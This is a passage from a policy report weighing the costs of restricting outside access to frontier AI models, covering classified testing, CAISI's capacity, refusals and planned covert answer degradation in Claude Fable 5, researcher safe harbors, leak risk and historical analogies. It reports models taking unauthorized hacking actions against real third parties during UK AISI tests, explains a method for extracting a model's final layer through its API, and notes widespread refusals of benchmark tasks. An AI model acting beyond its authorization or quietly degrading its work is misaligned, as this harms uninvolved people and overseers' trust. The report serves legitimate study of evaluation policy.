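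The same system card reports results for biology, but its section on nuclear risk is a single paragraph with no results. In one biology trial, people with basic internet resources scored 25 percent on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The improvement, a factor of 2.53, was below the 2.8 that Anthropic set as the acceptable limit. Because the card gives these details, outsiders can dispute the limit or object that each group had only 8 to 10 people.

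The partnership's main public product is the nuclear classifier, and the false alarms it raised in real use should have been expected. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier correctly labeled 96.2 percent of more than 300 artificial prompts in a test. It detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, so about 73 percent of the prompts must have been harmful, leaving roughly 80 harmless ones out of 300. With so few harmless prompts, the true false alarm rate could still be nearly 4 percent.

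There is better evidence that the classifier catches what it should. Anthropic was using it experimentally on a portion of Claude's traffic when the company's red team, who didn't know it was running, sent Claude some deliberately worrying prompts. The classifier flagged them.

In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud environment with enterprise authorization for Secret Restricted Data, which it built with Amazon Web Services to connect its laboratories, plants and other sites. The announcement doesn't mention the Claude tests, which presumably ran on a different system because they took place in a top secret environment. The new cloud could spare a future team the eight months that the example allows for a computer system, if somebody installs a frontier model there and the questions are classified no higher than Secret.

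### CAISI's 40 evaluations

CAISI's first agreements with developers date from August 2024. NIST doesn't specify whether CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 starts then, but if it does, CAISI averaged about two a month. If each evaluation took one to four weeks, no more than two were under way at a time on average, which a small staff could manage.

Cleared rooms and staff elsewhere in government could explain this pace only if many of the evaluations were classified, and nobody has disclosed how many were. NIST said that the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "support" testing in classified environments, but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there. The 40 evaluations came before those agreements could have produced much. CAISI is formally tasked with leading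 unclassified evaluations, and it has also examined a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights.

A simpler explanation is that most of the evaluations needed no secure room, clearance or classified computer, and that developers did some of the preparation. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI a range of versions of its systems, from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so the testers could develop an attack on the easiest version and then adapt it to the harder ones. It also gave them its detailed lists of prohibited requests and its criteria for judging answers, which they would otherwise have had to write themselves.

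For classified work, CAISI can turn to other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, which Cybersecurity Dive reports will let officials test models in classified settings. An agency like NNSA could provide its own cleared people and rooms, so CAISI would avoid most of the 29 months. The plan makes sense, but there is no public example of the task force completing such a test. Existing infrastructure probably explains NNSA's quick start, but the evidence that it explains CAISI's quick start is much weaker.

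CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. At 23 evaluations a year, that is at most about $430,000 each, because the money also has to cover standards and CAISI's other duties. This excludes whatever other agencies spend on the experts they lend.

Demand for evaluations could easily outgrow CAISI's capacity. Five companies now have agreements with CAISI. If each submitted a model every two months, CAISI would receive 30 a year, about seven more than it could evaluate at its past pace. This is only an illustration, since CAISI's staff size and the number of models awaiting evaluation don't seem to be public. OpenAI, which depends on CAISI's testing, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

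Changes in leadership may also have slowed the work. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since also been acting director. Reuters relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center around April, and that a White House official later complained of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If a test needs the consent of both offices, it has to wait for the slower one. Putting the center under the White House could shorten that wait, though critics worry about how it would affect the findings.

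CAISI's work has also become harder to track. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. That same month, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the framework or a newer count of evaluations, outsiders can't tell which steps a test now requires or whether a queue has formed.

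### Projects that never started

NNSA and CAISI are government bodies that got access to the models. Their records would not include a team that gave up while waiting for a secure room, so the system can look faster than it is.

Suppose ten teams want to run a classified test. Three have every approval and finish in two months. The other seven each face a 29-month wait; six give up and one finishes. The four completed tests took just under nine months on average. If that last team had also given up, the average would have fallen to two months, even though approvals were no faster and one fewer test was completed.

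Published cases therefore can't show the typical delay or how many tests the delays prevented. Agencies could collect some of this information by recording every request for sponsorship, its date and, if it failed, the reason. The record would still leave out teams that never asked because they had heard how long the wait was.

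## What the restrictions cost universities and independent researchers

Many of the teams that never ask for a classified project are probably at universities. Most academic groups and small testing firms work with the public version of a model. They open an account, pay for their questions and publish the results. They don't need a clearance, but the developer can block their questions, change the model partway through a study or close their account.

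### Testing Claude Fable 5

The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Classifiers screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering before it reached the model. Anthropic's apps sent flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The coding agent Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's. Testers who used the API got a refusal and could retry the prompt on Opus 4.8.

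*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the restrictions affected four testing groups. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested the model before its release, found that it fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 also refused about 35 percent of the long computer tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Anthropic's own figure for all users was fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but these tests probably contain far more advanced science than ordinary use does. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because it keeps the questions secret, and Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days.

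Testers had to decide how to score the tasks that Fable 5 refused. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) says the company let Opus 4.8 answer them. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 then scored 93.18 percent and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56 percent and the model ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered more than a third of the questions, and neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows. The company's overall index barely changed, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, so anyone who looked only at that average would have missed the problem.

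Testers can also leave out the refused tasks, but this can bias a comparison. Tessl, a software company, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on the 917 tasks that both completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Fable 5 had refused another 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 completed. Counting those as zero would lower Fable 5's average to about 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would lead if it did as well on them as on the rest.

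The right score depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a product wants to know what customers get, including refusals. A safety researcher studying how dangerous the underlying model could be needs a version without the classifiers, and Anthropic doesn't offer one to the public.

#### Weaker answers without notice

Testers could at least count these refusals, but Anthropic had also planned to make Fable 5's answers worse, without telling the user, on requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. It could still have affected a large share of the requests from a group that studies how models are trained. Such a group might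 have published a finding that the model was bad at a task when Anthropic had deliberately made its answers worse.

Both critics and usual allies of the company objected, and within about a day Anthropic apologized and said it would make the restriction visible.

#### Results that nobody can repeat

Researchers can also lose access to a closed model in the middle of a study. On June 12, the programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. The script received its last answer just over four and a half hours after the Commerce Department's letter on foreign nationals reached Anthropic. An experiment that depended on the model would have stopped at about the same time.

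The version that came back on July 1 had the same name but a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that its score on a software engineering test fell roughly 10 points from June, to 54.8 percent. Nearly all of the drop came from tasks in diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.67 to 50.33 percent. Scores on professional office work hardly changed. A researcher who collected half a dataset in June and half in July would have measured two different systems, and the size of the error would have depended on the kind of task.

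Security researchers worried about a longer-lasting effect. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". That sounds too strong, given that Fable 5 returned less than three weeks later, but Mercor's results suggest that the new classifier made the model less useful for some of this work.

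Refusals remained common with the next version, Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, and that counting those tasks as failures lowers the score from 85.02 to 79.03 percent. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data, found that on several of its benchmarks most refusals came after the model had started the analysis. In a typical case, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, which the tester paid for without getting a result. If something in the data causes the refusals, the missing results also aren't a random sample.

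### Prices and access programs

Artificial Analysis paid about $2,200 to run Fable 5 once on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. This was the most it had paid for any model. According to The Decoder, customers also pay for requests that go to the fallback model.

Looking for rare behavior costs even more, because it can take 30,000 samples of a single prompt. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 30,000 samples of a 100-token prompt with 500-token answers would cost $780. A study of 100 such prompts would cost $78,000, plus the cost of the people or software needed to judge three million answers.

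Developers offer some help. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describe small grants for research on safety and related subjects. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) and a separate announcement by Anthropic describe larger programs, but these mainly support people who use AI for other kinds of science.

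| Program | What it offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for safety researchers | Usually $1,000 in API credits | Standard models only; usual rules apply |
| OpenAI, for research on risks and responsible use | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Public models only; usual rules apply |
| OpenAI, for academics | A year of access worth about $200 a month, for 100,000 researchers | No weights or training data |
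| Anthropic, for scientists | 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions; up to $50,000 in credits per project | Biologists and chemists get only Opus models |

A $1,000 grant would pay for less than half of one run of Humanity's Last Exam. It may also arrive too late. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and takes another four to six weeks to pay, so a researcher who just misses a review waits about four months for the money. Anthropic reviews applications monthly but sometimes receives thousands in a week, and it doesn't reply to applicants it rejects.

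More money wouldn't solve the access problem, because neither grant program includes unreleased models or versions with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's program doesn't cover fine-tuning either, though experiments suggest it is the most useful form of access to add first beyond ordinary queries. OpenAI's separate safety fellowship provides a stipend and mentors but no access to the company's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

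Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argues for a program that gives academics and nonprofits access to models without the safeguards. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, the only objection he accepts is that the developer has to know who its customers are. That seems too optimistic for biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model could give someone building a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. A verified academic can still misuse a model or lose control of an account.

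Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it would otherwise have had to delay the model for weeks or months. By August it had cut fallbacks on biology questions by about 85 percent, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. It still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so researchers who study biological risk gained little. Anthropic has since enrolled the first life scientists in a program for vetted users, which partly supports Lambert's idea. But the program is for biology and drug development, and a similar one for safety researchers would need its own rules.

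### Account bans and a safe harbor

A researcher testing whether a model's safeguards work has to try to break them, which can look exactly like misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic hold grant recipients to their ordinary usage rules. OpenAI tells researchers to appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake. Nobody seems to have published a count of researchers who lost accounts this way or avoided a subject for fear of losing theirs.

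The proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a promise not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. It would have to cover account bans as well as lawsuits, since protection from a lawsuit doesn't help a researcher who can no longer use the model. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection and urged policymakers to make a safe harbor a priority. The Federation of American Scientists made a similar case in 2024, arguing that company rules prevented outsiders from checking whether someone could break a model's safeguards in ways that threatened national security.

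Progress since then has mostly been voluntary. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published standard terms that companies can adopt to authorize good-faith testing of their AI systems. CyberScoop compares the terms with a Justice Department policy, then four years old, of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main US hacking law. That policy applies to prosecutors, so a company can still close a researcher's account. Bills on frontier models in states such as New York and Massachusetts put duties on large developers but don't include a safe harbor for researchers.

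Anthropic makes exceptions for some researchers. Those who work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process, and the company labels their accounts once they are approved. Specialists in jailbreaks can apply to a program that pays for reports of flaws. Because of the labels, Anthropic can already tell approved testing from ordinary use. But researchers without a close contact at the company have no obvious way to get a label, and people who plan to criticize the company may be the least likely to have such a contact. An independent body that verified researchers and their projects could make the system fairer, although it would also have to keep out attackers posing as academics.

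### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by downloading an open-weight model. They can fine-tune it and study its activations, and no company can suspend their account or change the model during the study. Other groups can repeat the experiment on the same weights.

The main scientific drawback of relying on open models is that the best closed models are ahead, though estimates of the gap vary. UK AISI found that recent open models match closed models released four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), puts open models less than a year behind. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones in two other security evaluations. The results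 may differ because the evaluations used different tests. By late July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

Even a gap of a few months between closed and open models matters for research on new dangers. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated network attack. A university group with only open models would have had to wait for one of them to reach that level before studying the capability, while Mythos Preview was already in use.

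Methods carry over from open to closed models better than measurements do. Researchers have developed prompts on open models that also got past the safeguards of closed ones, and a method that uses fine-tuning to detect hidden behavior could work on any model whose developer allows fine-tuning. A measurement of how often one model misbehaves is much less likely to hold for another. Even two consecutive Claude models differed almost fivefold in how often they mentioned being tested.

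Tools that read activations usually have to be rebuilt for each model. A White House adviser said Kimi K3's developer trained it on Fable 5's answers. Even if that's right, a probe made for one wouldn't fit the other, because training on a model's answers doesn't reproduce its weights. Researchers also can't use open models to test how well a closed product's classifiers, account checks and monitoring work, because those are part of the developer's service rather than the model.

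The computers are expensive too, especially for fine-tuning. A group that can't afford them has to study a smaller model, which makes it harder to know whether its findings apply to the most capable models.

### Secret and controlled work on campus

Open models don't help with questions that depend on classified information. To study those questions, a university needs cleared staff and an accredited room (a SCIF), like any contractor. There seems to be no public, documented figure for what a university has paid for one. Classified work can also conflict with publishing research and training students from many countries, which are part of a university's purpose but not that of most companies.

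The US government has long tried to keep campus research open. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, such results should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification when national security requires control. The aim was to separate open work clearly from secret work. Controlled unclassified information fits neither category, because it isn't secret but access to it is still restricted.

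Export rules also generally exempt the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so, which lets foreign students take part. A sponsor may briefly review a paper to check that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's confidential information, but the project can lose the exemption if the sponsor can veto the findings. A university would risk losing it under an agreement like METR's with OpenAI, which let the company block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

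The exemption also covers only what the research produces. Suppose a developer lent a university a closed model's weights, and the government treated them as controlled technology. A student on a foreign visa might need a license to work with them, even if everyone on the project could read and publish the final paper. The professor would have to divide the group by immigration status or turn down the weights.

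Restrictions are harder to manage when instructions arrive late. MITRE found that defense programs frequently send out their rules for classified and controlled information after the partners have agreed who will do what, and that parts of the Department of Defense apply the rules on controlled information inconsistently. By the time the rules reach a university, a student may have built a thesis around the project. MITRE recommends deciding what needs protection before the department asks for bids, which would give a professor time to choose a different project. Its study included only 12 academic organizations, too few to show how often universities have these problems.

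Classified testing takes too long to suit students, even when the rules are clear. In the earlier worked example, a new team took 29 months to complete its first classified test, almost half of a five-year doctorate. The student might then have results that a thesis committee could not read without clearances.

Some universities do secret work in a separate institution, as MIT does with Lincoln Laboratory. This protects the open campus and makes good use of expensive rooms. But it moves the work to professional staff, and students who can't enter the laboratory don't learn how to do it.

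### Research that needs no special access

Much safety research is done without access to restricted models or secure facilities. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to work on safety questions for four months, and Anthropic says they mainly use open models and public APIs. More than 80 percent of the fellows in its earlier cohorts produced papers. Anthropic's later count says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65 percent have published work from their fellowship. The later percentage may be lower because it includes people who haven't finished. Most of the experiments on hidden knowledge and planted behavior described earlier also used open models, because the researchers had to alter the model to know the right answer.

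This is good evidence that capable people can produce useful work without special access. It is weaker evidence about researchers on their own, because the fellows had funding and mentors from inside Anthropic, who may know from unpublished work which ideas are worth trying. The company also chose the priorities. People who can use only open models will tend to pick questions they can study with those models, so we would expect a high publication rate even if the questions they set aside were more important.

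## Whether the restrictions are worth what they cost

Lost research doesn't by itself show that the restrictions are a mistake, because they may prevent something worse. The case for them rests on four claims:

1. Frontier models, and the results of tests on them, are valuable to attackers.
2. Giving outsiders access makes a theft or leak more likely.
3. The restrictions now in use make it less likely.
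4. That reduction is worth more than the research it costs.

All four have to be true. Someone could accept that spies want a model's weights and still think a three-day testing window does nothing to stop them.

### What an attacker would gain

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organization RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run stolen weights, a thief would need only the model's basic design and computers, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. The thief could then use the model without safeguards or monitoring.

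Test results are also valuable to an attacker, who would learn from stolen notes what harm a model can do and how to get past its protections. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators learn both when they can fine-tune the model and examine its safety classifiers.

Developers also want to protect their research methods, which employees can remember after they leave. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole two years' worth of methods could reach the same performance with one-eighth of the computing.

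The harm a theft would do is harder to estimate. RAND knew of one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. Somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA online in March 2023, and that July Meta let almost anyone download a better model, Llama 2. The leak therefore gave people about a four-month head start. UK AISI's finding that open models match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks within four to seven months suggests that a thief might gain a similar head start today.

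Someone could do far more damage in four months with a model like Mythos Preview than with LLaMA, which had no comparable hacking ability. Publicly known attacks are also a poor guide to the total. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced governments that they knew of had never become public.

### Whether outsiders make a leak more likely

LLaMA and a Mistral model both leaked through outsiders who had permission to use them. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and a copy was online about a week after the model was announced. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. These leaks are good evidence against handing out copies of the weights, but much weaker evidence against letting evaluators work through an interface that never gives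 them a copy.

Outsiders can learn something about a model's design even through an interface. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues did this using token probabilities. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, by a table of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = *W* × *h*

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while *d*, the width of the model, is only a few thousand. However many lists of scores an attacker collects, at most *d* of them can be independent, and the rest are combinations of those. The attacker can therefore learn *d* by counting the independent lists, and can recover the table *W* from the same data, apart from some mathematical ambiguity. The researchers recovered this table for two small OpenAI models for under $20, and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5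 Turbo's would cost under $2,000.

The attack recovers only *W*, the model's final layer. The researchers needed only the access that ordinary customers had, and OpenAI and Google responded by changing what customers could get from their APIs. A developer can withhold log-probabilities from the public and still give them to a few evaluators whose identities it knows and whose queries it records.

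An evaluator's ordinary results are also tiny compared with the model. A set of 30,000 answers, each 500 tokens long, takes up 60 megabytes at about four bytes per token. A trillion-weight model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, almost 17,000 times as much. A rival could train its own model on the answers instead of copying the weights, but it can collect many more answers by posing as a customer than an evaluator needs.

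The best-known failure of an invitation-only release involved Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. The group used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one member was a third-party contractor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no indication that the activity extended further.

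None of these accounts describes a theft of the weights or any harm to others. Still, outsiders were using a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Each additional organization with access brings its own contractors and passwords, and RAND lists suppliers with access to a company's data as a separate route for attackers. The intruders who took millions of US vetting files used login details stolen from a subcontractor. But the Mythos Preview case is not evidence that safety evaluators are a particular danger, since none of these accounts connects the group with an evaluator.

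Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, looked specifically at access for outside evaluators. They consulted 39 experts for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research body. Their list of seven risks includes theft of the model, accidental exposure and access that continues after the evaluator's work has ended. They give each risk an indicative severity rating, not a probability, and they leave out testing by government regulators. Google, which has an interest in the answer, helped to pay for the project. Even so, the researchers conclude that poorly understood security risks are holding evaluation back, because developers restrict access and evaluators lack the information they need.

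### Tests that endanger other people

UK AISI's July 2026 test exposed a danger other than model theft. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorized action aimed at real people or organizations that had nothing to do with the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

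The behavior began on July 25, and a security alert revealed it on July 28. UK AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were paying attention, not because of a technical barrier.

The developers' own testing programs had the same trouble, which weakens the incident as an argument for keeping models from independent testers. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed that their models broke into real organizations' systems during standard pre-release tests. One OpenAI case happened at Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for the company. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the two companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards,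 so they expected the tests to run differently. Outside testing does create that problem, but a written agreement could solve much of it.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On October 1, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By then it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. If the pause began on the day of the discovery, it lasted just over nine weeks, several times as long as evaluators usually get with a new model.

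Testing in a SCIF, cut off from the internet, would have prevented these attacks. Narrower network controls, which UK AISI already used in all its other evaluations, would probably have prevented them too and would have been far less burdensome.

### Whether the restrictions reduce the risk

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious threat. To protect against them, RAND's report recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and routing the remaining access through software that makes copying difficult. Limits on who can hold or copy the weights therefore have good support.

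Other restrictions are harder to defend in this way. A bar on foreign nationals doesn't protect against a careless American contractor. A short testing window gives a spy less time, but a spy with a way to copy the files at one gigabit per second could take 1,000 gigabytes in a little over two hours. An evaluator with three weeks of work can't finish it in a three-day window.

Attackers can also go around a restriction. RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and warned that strong security against one category doesn't protect a company from the others. The benefit of keeping evaluators out therefore depends partly on how well the company protects itself. Suppose that *p* is the chance of a theft directly from the company and *q* is the chance of a theft through outside evaluators. If the two are independent, the chance of a theft by at least one route is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1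 − *q*), and ending outside access lowers it by

*q* × (1 − *p*)

If *q* is 1 percent and *p* is 10 percent, ending outside access lowers the total risk by 0.9 percentage points. If *p* is 60 percent, it lowers the risk by only 0.4 points, because the attacker would probably have succeeded anyway. If company security can't stop a hostile country, as Geoffrey Irving has warned, excluding evaluators reduces the risk from such countries less than the risk from ordinary criminals. However, a hostile country might also be better at exploiting evaluators, which would raise *q* and offset some of this effect.

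Similar questions arise inside the companies. Compartmentalization means dividing secret work so that each person knows only the part they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the main way to protect research methods, since one planted or disgruntled employee could then reveal only one part. At their highest security level, nobody could belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, which they consider especially hard for AI research because people often have to combine ideas from several areas. Researchers could work on the protected methods only at approved sites, and some might have to live there.

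The experts consulted about measures like these disagreed sharply over whether the protection was worth the expense in a particular organization. Both sides generally accepted that security was necessary and that strong security would be expensive.

### The break-even rule

A restriction is worth having if

fall in the probability of a leak × harm from a leak > money spent + value of findings lost or delayed

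Suppose a restriction costs $50 million in all and a leak would do $10 billion of harm. To justify its cost, the restriction has to lower the probability of a leak by at least 0.5 percentage points ($50 million divided by $10 billion), for example from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Both dollar figures are assumptions, and the answer changes greatly with them. The table gives the smallest fall in probability, in percentage points, that would justify the cost.

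| Total cost | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $50 million | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| $500 million | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |

With a range from 0.01 to 50 points, the rule can support almost any policy until someone narrows down its terms.

#### The probability of a leak

RAND's experts scored each type of attack from 1 to 5 for feasibility, but these scores can't go into the rule because they are rough summaries of opinion and apply to attacks on an average technology company with only basic security.

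There have been too few evaluations to estimate the risk of a leak well. Besides CAISI's 40 or more, UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Even if none of these 70 or so led to a leak, the risk could still be about 4 percent per evaluation. It would take about 600 evaluations without a leak to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is below 0.5 percent. Some leaks may also go unnoticed.

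Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely. They add that companies often invite outside evaluations that no law requires, which suggests that the benefits may exceed the risks. But companies mostly give black-box access for short periods, so this doesn't show whether deeper access would be worth its risks.

#### The harm from a leak

The harm from a leak depends on who gets the model, what it can do and how soon they could have got something similar legally. It also depends on whose losses count. If a competitor learns a developer's trade secrets, the developer loses money, but the public may lose nothing. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* says developers refuse to open up their models' internals because they fear exposing such secrets.

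A developer that counts only its own losses will tend to restrict evaluators more than is good for the public, because leaked secrets hurt the developer, while other people bear most of the harm if a test misses a danger. For the same reason, it may spend too little on protecting a model whose theft would mostly hurt people outside the company.

Governments are better placed to count everyone's losses, but they rarely publish their reasoning. The US government doesn't seem to have published an estimate of the risk when it asked developers to withhold unreleased models from UK AISI, or when it dropped the request in October. The Straits Times described the reversal as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work.

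#### The value of lost findings

A missed danger can do as much harm as a leak. Suppose restricted access raises the chance that evaluators miss a danger by 0.3 percentage points, and that this danger would also do $10 billion of harm. The expected loss is $30 million, which, added to $20 million of direct spending, gives the $50 million in the example.

If both harms are ten times larger, the expected loss from missed findings rises to $300 million and the total cost to $320 million, which puts the break-even point at 0.32 percentage points. If the cost had stayed at $50 million, the break-even point would have been only 0.05. However large the two harms become, if they grow in proportion, the restriction still has to lower the risk of a leak by more than 0.3 points. High stakes make a tiny reduction in that risk worthwhile only if the restriction doesn't let equally serious dangers through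 testing.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make rigorous claims about whether people could lose control of a model. Apollo does this kind of testing and would benefit from more access, but experiments also support its warning by showing that fine-tuning can uncover knowledge that prompts miss.

A defender of restriction can reply that a delayed finding usually still arrives, while nobody can recall a leaked model. This is a good reason to be more careful about sharing the weights than about allowing queries, because a developer can close an evaluator's account at any time. It is a weaker reason to limit testing before a release, because if evaluators miss a danger and the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall those either.

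### Evidence from other restricted research

There is little measured evidence about AI, so the nearest substitute is research on older restrictions. None of the three cases below is a close match, but each gives some idea of what happens to a field when a government limits who may work in it or what they may know.

#### Dangerous pathogens

After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and news organizations in 2001, Congress tightened the rules for research on the most dangerous pathogens. Laboratories had to register, and their staff had to pass a government security check. The rules barred some people from the work, including those convicted of serious crimes and most citizens of countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism.

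Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) measured the effects of the new rules in a *PNAS* study. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the rules, recorded who collaborated on them, and compared the totals with research funding. As a control, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules didn't cover.

The field grew, contrary to critics' fears, with more researchers, more papers and more organizations working together. But funding per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. Researchers also entered and left the field faster than before, which didn't happen in the control group.

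If AI testing suffered a similar loss of efficiency, CAISI would need another $10 million to $40 million a year to get the results its present $10 million budget would buy without the restrictions. To justify that extra spending alone, the restrictions would have to lower the yearly risk of a $10 billion leak by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. This suggests that money is a fairly small part of the problem and that missed dangers and the chance of a leak matter more.

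The comparison has serious weaknesses. Federal funding for biodefense rose steeply after the attacks, and new laboratories take years to produce papers, so the rules probably caused only some of the extra cost. The new funding may also have masked a loss of research caused by the rules, and AI evaluators can't count on a similar increase in funding. An approved biology laboratory can keep its own samples, while an AI evaluator depends on a company that can withdraw the model. Dias and colleagues didn't measure whether the rules prevented an attack, so their study covers the cost of restriction but not its benefit.

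#### Secret patents in the Second World War

The economist Daniel Gross has studied the costs and benefits of one restriction, the secrecy orders that the US patent office issued on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War. Many of the applications were in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

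*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) compared patenting in fields affected by secrecy orders with patenting in other fields. The orders seem to have kept sensitive inventions out of public view. But companies moved their research away from the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also made the inventions harder to sell and slowed later work that built on them.

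The long aftermath is the most relevant finding for AI. The June directive kept the public from Fable 5 for less than three weeks, and the request about UK AISI seems to have lasted up to six weeks. Nobody has yet measured whether researchers concluded that they could lose a model at any time and chose safer subjects. If they did, the number of weeks understates the harm to research.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect in AI. Wartime secrecy orders took away inventors' chance to profit from patents, which safety researchers don't usually seek. The orders also hid finished inventions from other people, while limits on model access affect researchers before they have found anything. A researcher who loses access to one model can often switch to another.

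#### Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

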